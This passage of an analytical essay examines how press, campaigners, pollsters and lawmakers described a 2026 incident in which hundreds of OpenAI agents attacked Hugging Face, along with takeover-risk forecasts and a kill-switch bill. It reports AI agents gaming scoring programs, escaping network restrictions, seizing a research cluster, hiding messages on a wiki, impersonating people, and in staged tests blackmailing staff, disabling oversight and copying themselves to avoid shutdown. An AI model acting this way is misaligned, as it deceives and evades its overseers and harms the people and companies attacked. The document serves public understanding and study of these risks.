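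Accounts of the agents' "sacrifices" are also partly accurate. Some agents did give up their own chances to get information for others. But Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Patel in a later interview that agents would accept the loss only if it greatly helped the others. Patel suggested an ordinary explanation, that earlier training may have given agents a shared reward. If so, readers who picture heroic self-sacrifice misunderstand why the agents did it.

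Part of the question of whether the agents "wanted" anything could be tested. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. People do this with chess computers, and it works whether or not the computer has feelings. Applied to the July agents, this approach predicts that they would have changed tactics if the obstacle had changed. Cotra thinks that if they had read that people check the results, they would probably have launched a similar effort to fool people. Agents with only a fixed habit of attacking scoring programs wouldn't adapt like that. Researchers could test this with both versions of the rules, but not on the main model, because OpenAI no longer lets anyone evaluate it.

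Neither Patel's argument nor the security findings depend on whether the agents are conscious. But Gizmodo's headline presented the dispute as a debate about AI consciousness, so readers may have thought Patel was claiming the agents could feel.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agreed with Seth and wanted a drier style, like that of a plane crash report. That would work well if it still stated the agents' purpose. "About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, many of them to learn how a scoring program worked" is dry, accurate and easy to understand. Without the purpose, the attack would look random, and readers would miss the most important thing about it. But calling the agents "giddy" doesn't help anyone predict or prevent another attack.

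Human comparisons can also make AI seem less dangerous than it is. Patel raised this in the interview with Cotra, saying we "should actually avoid anthropomorphizing these AIs" where their motives differ from ours. Someone who pictured 1,200 Macedonians would expect at least a few informers, since human conspiracies often fail because somebody talks. But none of the 1,200 agents alerted a person. Many were copies of one model with similar instructions, so if one joined, the others probably would too.

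Word choice also affects whom people hold responsible. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of news articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found a major divide between describing AI as a passive tool and describing it as something like a mind. The professionals used such descriptions partly to work out who was responsible for what AI does. Catalini and Patel were on opposite sides of this divide, which helps explain why they agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what the story was.

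### How the retellings spread

Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explained that Patel's civilization metaphor was easy to grasp because AI models communicate in English, which made the message board look "eerily like a bunch of people speaking to each other".

In the newsletter *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) recommended Patel's and Cotra's accounts and emphasised the agents' "selflessness", which he thought made them "a scary foe". Platformer then quoted Cotra, Patel and Clark in a single column. All four relied on the same two reports, though someone who read them all might think that four independent sources had confirmed the story.

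By mid-September the story had reached campaigners. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) credited the term "civilizations" to Patel and added that the agents had investigated "their own mortality". The agents had actually investigated how the scorer would judge them when their runs ended. Two weeks earlier, Patel had used death as a figure of speech for the end of a run, but the new wording made it sound like a finding about what AI fears.

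### Ajeya Cotra's "more than 50%"

Cotra's most quoted remark is that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. It comes from the personal post on Planned Obsolescence in which Cotra called the incident a warning shot. As Patel quoted it, the sentence began "Compared to the reward hacks we know of from just six months ago".

Cotra used "50% of the way" to describe how far the agents' behaviour had moved from ordinary cheating towards what a takeover would require. The figure is easily misread as a probability, but a hiker halfway up a mountain doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of reaching the top. It also has no clear meaning without the comparison with earlier cheating, which provides the starting point. "Feels like" marks the figure as an impression, since Cotra had no scale on which to measure it.

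After readers asked what Cotra meant, a longer explanation appeared in the post on 30 August. Cotra expected that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Cotra found it "plausible" that this could lead to a takeover, as the agents brought in newer models and compromised the systems meant to catch them. The six-month forecast therefore applies only to the ability to set up the operation, and Cotra gave no date for the later steps.

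Platformer quoted the longer version but left out the comparison with earlier reward hacks. It kept the paragraphs about the hidden operation, so a patient reader could work out that the 50% wasn't a forecast. It also corrected its own earlier claim that the agents were trying to get the answers, and made clear that Cotra was writing on a personal blog. But it wrongly credited METR's report with showing that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's systems. That finding came from OpenAI's report and concerned days METR hadn't studied.

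A long interview can be more accurate than a news story for anyone who listens to the end, because it has room for details that short coverage rarely includes. On the podcast, Cotra said one of the most comforting aspects of the incident was that the agents "barely even thought about humans". Cotra also thinks they lacked the permissions to start new agents during the week METR studied. When Patel, the host, suggested that a hacking test had put the agents in the mood for crime, Cotra replied that METR found no particular evidence of this. The impossible tasks seemed to matter more, since a model in an impossible biology test had also broken out and cheated.

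### Paul Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted his opening at length. In it, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

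Christiano gave several easily confused estimates that week and the next. Three come from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November.

| Estimate | Period | Condition | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" of takeover | Three years | None stated | Lecture |
| "Something like a coin flip" for takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | Lecture |
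| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover | One year | None stated | Podcast |
| "Significantly more than a 10% risk" of takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them much | Podcast |
| "Maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything | One year | Developers don't slow down | Podcast |

The coin-flip estimate is the easiest to distort, because it sounds like an unconditional forecast when its condition is left out. Suppose the risk is 50% if companies race and 20% if governments slow them down, and that each course is equally likely. The overall risk would then be 35% (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%), and the lower figure would be a strong reason to slow down. A headline that gave only the 50% would overstate the overall risk and hide that people can reduce it. Christiano said the risk would remain "exceptionally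 high" even if governments acted, but the passages Wells quoted give no figure for that case.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, made the biggest changes. Wilkins opened by suggesting that a coin toss may be the "best odds" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". This shortened Christiano's time frame from three years to one and presented his estimate for reckless development as the best available odds. Wilkins later quoted Christiano's condition in full, which contradicted the article's first sentence.

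The headline was closer to another remark that Wilkins quoted, in which Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people couldn't live normally because they were dead, enslaved or affected by "collateral damage". That outcome is broader than a takeover, so the 20% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 10% from the podcast. The headline left out both the 20% and the collateral damage.

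Another remark from the lecture spread widely by itself. Christiano thinks that "for most people in this room", the most likely cause of death is an AI accident. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) opened with Christiano's exact words, but its headline replaced "most people in this room" with "you", which extended the claim to readers for whom it is wrong, such as 90-year-olds.

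Wells' subheading went further: "AI will probably kill most of us". The most likely cause of death needn't be a probable one. If someone had a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident and a smaller chance of dying from any other single cause, the AI accident would be the most likely cause, but they would still have a 70% chance of dying from something else. The article itself quoted Christiano more fully than most of the coverage did, but more people probably saw the exaggerated subheading than read the fuller quotation.

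Other reporters kept more of the original. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) kept the three years in its headline, but as a "three-year alarm bell", without giving the odds. The full headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) included the probability, the period and a version of the condition, that the laboratories fail to act first, which shows that one headline can fit all three. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reported the higher risk if developers race ahead. Its "about 10%" is slightly more precise than Christiano's own words, which placed the risk nearer to 10% than to 1%.

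Constantin also reported that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. But several headlines identified him only as an OpenAI board member, which could suggest that the company agreed with him or that he was revealing inside information. He is a leading expert, but experts' estimates of the probability of losing control of AI vary widely.

The title of Patel's interview continues "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". This refers to the one-in-three chance of superintelligence, and Patel's summary below the title gave both the figure and the condition. The title is fair if readers notice that it describes what an AI could do. Readers who remember it as a one-in-three chance that an AI *will* overthrow the government within a year would more than triple Christiano's estimate.

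### How sceptics drop evidence

People who dismiss the danger can distort the evidence in the same ways. In May 2026, two months before the intrusion, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to US Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. The episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), made some good points. They noted that Sanders had gone from describing something that might happen to describing a "runaway train with no brakes" that companies were already building. Hanna also objected that the panel paid too little attention to the people who decide which critical systems to connect AI to. Those decisions are the opportunity step in the chain from goal to harm, and they were a large part of what went wrong that summer.

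The hosts played short clips and interrupted them. One panellist, David Krueger, explained that people who worry about losing control aren't talking about chatbots. The hosts stopped the recording there, and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, joked that the goalposts had moved. When they let Krueger continue, he said he meant agents that act by themselves. Nearly all the evidence on escape and sabotage depends on the distinction between chatbots and agents.

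Bender replied that an agent is a text generator connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Calling the actions "random" leaves out what tests had found. For instance, Anthropic had reported a month earlier that when Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in training, it used the access to complete its task. Maréchal spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the worry was "cuckoo", although in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described wide disagreement among experts. Nobody on the podcast could have known about the July attack, but this evidence was already public.

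The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took more care over a similar story. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks. He argued that Coxon could testify to what people at the companies were thinking, but that his claim about the chance of extinction was speculation outside his expertise. Interviewers could easily draw the same distinction by asking guests which of their statements come from things they have seen. Marcus also told readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, which is a forecast that needs evidence as much as Coxon's did.

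Moody (2026) took a better sceptical approach in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, rejecting "rogue" as clickbait but describing the incidents in detail, including agents that pretended to be people. A reader could share Moody's dislike of the word and still be worried by what the agents did.

### Do laboratories profit from frightening stories?

Critics often accuse AI companies of advertising their products by scaring people. Dooms thinks the talk of rogue models has kept people from scrutinizing OpenAI's technical blunders and even earned the company admiration, as if it had "given birth to a superpower". According to Platformer, investors see talk of slowing down as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies seek rules that would hold back their competitors.

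Companies' disclosures provide a test of the advertising charge. A company that wanted to advertise would publicise its models' strength and keep quiet about its mistakes. OpenAI's first account fits this fairly well, since it praised the models' abilities and left out the earlier warnings, but the August report fits much less well because it documented those warnings.

The investors' charge is harder to test, because sincere and cynical companies might ask for the same rules. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Anthropic, called on the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead, but it could also cost them a great deal of money, and many signatories have no obvious way to profit from it.

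Wilkins questioned Christiano's sincerity, asking why he would sit on OpenAI's board if he believed his own warnings. Christiano may hope to change the company from inside. He told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security is too weak, which doesn't seem intended to promote OpenAI. A speaker's motives don't determine whether a claim is true, so the records of the July attack would contain the same evidence even if OpenAI had published them out of greed.

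Failing to report incidents also does harm. Cotra told Patel that no authority requires AI companies to track or report such incidents, and Platformer noted that OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail. Moody described another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Some of their edits date from May, but the public learned of the case only in September, and OpenAI had apparently known for months. Other companies could have checked their own systems for similar behaviour that summer if they had known what to look for.

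If critics treat every disclosure as advertising, companies will have even less reason to publish bad news. A company that searches its records, as Anthropic did, already risks looking worse than one that doesn't. Patel suspects that the public learned about the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster only because agents had first attacked another company, which noticed and announced it.

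## What the stories do to public opinion

By autumn 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Polls can't show whether misleading stories about AI blackmail and escape caused this concern, because people could also have got it from films, the July attack itself, or accurate accounts of the attack. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers decide who reads what, but polls cover a broader range of people and measure what they think after ordinary exposure to the news.

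### Human-sounding words

Critics of anthropomorphic language assume that saying a model "thinks" or "decides" changes how readers picture AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, passed a short quiz on them, and answered more questions.

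Most participants read neutral articles about either language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix. Hou and colleagues had edited the articles into two versions. According to one version of the language model article, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". According to the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited warnings about the dangers of AI.

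Hou and colleagues measured fear of losing control by asking how strongly people agreed, for example, that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. The wording of the articles made almost no difference. Across both technologies, readers of the two versions differed by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The data were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as they were if it had one.

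The result is less clear for the articles about language models alone. Agreement fell by about 0.12 points less among readers of the human-sounding version, the direction critics would predict, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. Reading one such article therefore probably has at most a small effect, and the study does not establish whether it has any when the subject is chatbots.

People may also imagine a mind without any help from the writer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and saw a scene of pursuit and fear. If people see motives in moving shapes, removing the word "think" from an article about chatbots may not stop readers from seeing motives in the chatbots. Hou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

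Their neutral articles were also much milder than an escape story, in which the wording often implies a factual claim. Readers of ABC News' story about the July attack learned from the word "decided", rightly or wrongly, that no person had chosen the target. The word "think" in a general explanation of how chatbots work implies nothing comparable. A more relevant experiment would give one group a story about rogue AI breaking free in July and another group a story about agents trying to fool a scoring program, then ask both groups what the agents were after and whether they are still on the loose.

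### Warnings of danger

The 97 people who read warnings changed their minds more. Their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less favourable on a five-point scale, equivalent to two in five readers moving one step, for example from "neutral" to "slightly negative". Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. People who read the neutral articles moved slightly in the opposite direction on both questions.

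The warnings included Anthropic's article about its 16-model blackmail study. One quiz question asked what kind of experiments Anthropic had run, and the correct answer was artificial simulations. Many of these readers therefore probably knew that the blackmail was staged, and their views still shifted. But they also read a survey of catastrophic risks and a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, so nobody can tell how much the blackmail study contributed.

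Hou and colleagues found no clear change in this group's fear of losing control. That may understate the effect of the warnings, because the questions people answered after reading made stronger claims than the ones they had answered before. It is easier to agree that advanced AI may become harder to override than that nobody will be able to turn it off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, whatever people had read:

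| Articles | Change in agreement with loss-of-control statements |
|---|---|
| Warnings of danger | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-sounding wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-sounding wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |

Comparing the groups with each other is a fairer test, but Hou and colleagues didn't do this for the warnings. Agreement fell about 0.2 points less among people who read warnings than among those who read about language models, and nearly 0.6 points less than among those who read about recommendation systems. So the warnings probably did make people more worried about losing control.

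The table also shows that an article's subject mattered more than its wording. One likely reason is that one of the articles about language models said AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, and a later statement made the same point. This result supports Hou and colleagues' conclusion that people respond more to a text's content than to its style.

The paper also reports "strong evidence" that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the warnings. But this claim rests on a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is in the range the paper treats as inconclusive.

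### Whether one fear displaces another

Some critics say that talk of extinction frightens people and distracts them from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as beneficial.

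The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry. So the argument that these stories distract from present harms seems to be wrong about individual readers. It could still be right about institutions, because a legislative committee may have time for a hearing on discrimination or extinction but not both.

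Single-session experiments have other limits. Hou and colleagues measured opinions minutes after people finished reading, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. They also couldn't test whether the effects of seeing a hundred similar headlines over two years would add up or whether readers would get bored. Their participants were paid to read to the end and had to pass a quiz, whereas many people see only a headline. Outside an experiment, people also choose what they read, and someone may click on more stories about AI because they already fear it.

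### The polls of autumn 2026

The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reported that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The press release opened by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so the poll's own publicity used the language of the escape stories.

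Given the words "could potentially", someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 could reasonably say they are concerned. Other pollsters have asked stricter questions and got much lower numbers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from before the July disclosure, found that 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which people said how likely they thought extinction was.

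| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said this was likely |

The questions are different enough to explain the whole gap, so the percentages don't show that fear of extinction has nearly tripled since June. A person could consistently give the more worried answer to the first question and the less worried answer to the other two.

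Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. People who feared both had to choose, so the share of Americans who worry about autonomous agents could be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

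Keeping AI under human control is also a popular goal. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October. But about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Few people would probably say that human control of AI is unimportant, so we can learn little from their answers about what they think might go wrong.

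Most of Quinnipiac's respondents (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

A pollster can also put a news story into the question. In September 2025, four months after the first blackmail headlines, the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% agreed that AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", with chemical or nuclear weapons and "blackmailing users" as examples. Claude had threatened fictional staff, but the question described blackmail of users, and "be used" suggests that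 a person is behind it. Because the question combined the examples, the 63% doesn't show how many people believed the one about blackmail.

### Comparing opinion before and after July

The escape stories of the past two years have not visibly raised the public's general concern about AI, which rose earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share saying yes rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026, after the blackmail stories of 2025 and the Mythos Preview escape of April 2026.

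Adults under 30 are an exception, since their concern has kept rising. The full title of Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also describes them as "concerned it will take jobs". Fear of job loss is a more ordinary explanation than fear of rogue machines.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, which makes it easier to detect a real change. It interviewed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65.4%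 to 67.9%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

However, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in the same four months. Americans can therefore change their minds about AI quickly, at least on a local issue like this. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, so these results are only a baseline for more general attitudes.

Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the July disclosure. In its Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of 30 March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The March poll covered 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and a two-point drop is well within the margin of error for that sample size. The summer's events therefore had no visible effect on answers to this question,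 but it is about daily life, and someone could fear rogue agents and still find a chatbot useful.

The larger rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Fear of unemployment could explain this rise at least as well as the blackmail stories that appeared during that period. Over the same months, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

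In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,559 adults from 25 to 27 July, within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, 63% said it was advancing too quickly. Small differences in wording may explain the drop, since few people would conclude that a real attack by AI agents had calmed the public. Such differences could just as easily produce a rise that somebody then blames on the media. Another YouGov survey, from 18–21 September, was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

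Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, far below Quinnipiac's 55% in the same year. But Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025, so the 2026 result is a sharp rise from 2025 but almost unchanged from 2023.

Even a clear rise after July would not have shown how much the coverage affected opinion. People learned about the attack from the news, so a poll can't separate their reaction to the event from their reaction to the way journalists described it. Someone who read a careful account and became more worried wasn't misled. Opinion could also have shifted that summer and autumn because leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections.

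The lack of a rise is also only weak evidence that the coverage had no effect. Frightening and reassuring stories could have cancelled each other out, or the coverage could have changed what people feared without changing how many were afraid. A better study would ask the same people about specific dangers before and after a major story, and record what they had read about it. Annenberg already has a suitable panel, so it would only need to add the questions.

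### What people think could go wrong

People play a larger part in the public's threat model than in the headlines. Quinnipiac's respondents chose human misuse over autonomous agents, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Hou and colleagues also asked participants to rank who was responsible when AI caused harm, for example when a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies. On average, participants ranked the user first, the developer or operator second and the AI last. Reading the warnings did not clearly change these rankings.

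In this respect, the public's view fits the technical evidence better than a story about a machine with a grudge does, because human decisions created much of the opportunity for the 2026 incidents. But Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between humans and agents, which left no good answer for anyone who feared an attack that depended on both, as the July attack did.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios, based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a cook asks Waso for recipes that are safe for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as collecting data improperly.

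If the same is true of agents, people will notice the break-in and miss the impossible tasks, the monitors that weren't running and the warnings in May. They will see the bad goal and the serious harm at either end of the chain, but have little idea how the system got its opportunity or why nobody stopped it. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues studied chatbots. The polls can't confirm it either, since pollsters mostly ask whether people are worried and seldom ask about the steps in between. They could ask how long a company would take to notice that its own AI was attacking somebody. In July it took OpenAI about eight days, which few people would probably guess.

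Films supply some of the public's ideas about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI, and said that "people relate to that". But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Some people who mention killer robots are mainly worried about something else.

The public also worries about AI making important decisions without supervision, a danger that escape stories leave out. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. One of the researchers said people seem to "draw the line" at unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives. This resembles the worry about passive loss of control, which makes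 a poor headline because no AI escapes. Many people seem to object to it anyway.

Most of these fears are about other people or society as a whole. In a survey of 2,519 Americans in autumn 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% considered it that risky for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so many of them were presumably thinking of a different risk, or hadn't connected the danger to their own lives.

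Jain's poll suggests that even people who expect AI to cause human extinction often give it little political weight. Although 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since people can care about an issue outside their top two, or may think that voting won't help. But politicians shouldn't assume that people who expect AI to end humanity will vote accordingly.

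## How lawmakers and governments use the stories

Lawmakers rarely explain how a news story affected them, so its influence on a law is hard to prove. A story can lead a committee to ask about something it might otherwise have ignored. It can supply an argument for a measure that somebody has already drafted. It can also lead lawmakers to change the definitions in a law, which determine what companies must report and when a government can intervene. Lawmakers have often used stories about AI blackmail and escape as arguments, but there is much less evidence that the stories changed what any law requires.

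### Getting on the agenda

On 4 September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the UK's minister for AI. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's letter, begins with the July attack and indirectly acknowledges press coverage with the words "as has been widely reported". It refers to "several OpenAI agents", which understates the number, since METR had reported nine days earlier that about 700 agents joined the attack.

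The story may have been less prominent than "widely reported" suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, was amazed at "how far down I had to scroll" to find it. One person's news feed is weak evidence, but prominence matters because a story can't draw people's attention to an issue if they never see it.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California state legislators held a hearing on the attack on 10 August and that the attorney general announced an investigation. The hearing and investigation were responses to the attack itself, so they provide little evidence about the effect of words like "rogue".

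Stories also reach lawmakers through campaign groups. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support when he opened a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI later endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States. Politicians in two countries who use similar arguments may have heard them from the same campaigners.

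Lawmakers can also draw on official warnings. Three weeks before Lord Hunt's debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The blackmail test came up in the debate that followed, but only as supporting evidence.

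### The blackmail test in the House of Lords

In that debate, one member said, "We have already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like", and gave the example of an Anthropic system that "attempted to blackmail its managing engineer" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). The speaker said this was an experiment, but the engineer was fictional and Anthropic did not lose control of the system.

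The Bishop of Hereford went further on 29 January, telling the Lords that "early experimental examples of super AI have prioritised their own survival", to the point of threatening to blackmail their programmers. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, by lovkush, reproduces the passage. Church Times reported that he concluded a moratorium was "the only safe way forward" until machines could have human virtues and safe means of shutdown.

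Claude Opus 4 was an ordinary commercial model, far from "super AI", and the test couldn't establish that survival was its motive. But the bishop presented the test as though researchers had already seen a super AI try to survive. A moratorium might still be a good idea, because the argument for one concerns systems that don't exist yet.

The House of Lords Library gave members a more careful account in a briefing for one of the January debates, describing "high uncertainty" about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control.

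In the House of Commons, the MP Alex Sobel proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. His description is a forecast. Palisade Research's tests of whether models resist shutdown and copy themselves make it somewhat more plausible, but the tests used much weaker models.

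The American sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act referred to the staged tests less directly. In his office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu warned that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention", but he didn't name a test. The release also quoted a supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who said that "in controlled testing" models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers "to avoid being shut down". Unlike most headlines, Chaudhry's statement mentioned that this happened in controlled tests. But he left out that researchers had ordered some of the models to achieve their goals at all costs, and the tests can't confirm the motive he gave.

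### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. The bill looked like a response to the incident, and one news story that Lieu republished had the headline *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI did. Public accounts of the attack therefore can't have inspired the draft. They may explain why the sponsors introduced it that week, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

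The sponsors used the attack to argue for the bill. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that Congress should pass it that year because advanced models were "already doing, as you noted, unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Lieu was crediting the interviewer, so a journalist helped supply the argument. By late November Lieu was the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted the bill passed before the next Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

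The press release named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that "went rogue" and hacked Hugging Face. METR later found that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents, but the sponsors could hardly have known this, since Sol was the only model OpenAI had named. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) was even less accurate. It called the incident "ChatGPT's automated attack", which suggests that the product on people's phones was responsible. This matters because the bill mainly concerns products on the market.

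It would apply to companies that offer others access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. The department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or returning to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

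In an emergency, the department could order a company to take any of these steps, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

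The department could give such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. News stories tended to omit this condition. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, described a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous", though the bill's text doesn't allow an order on that ground alone.

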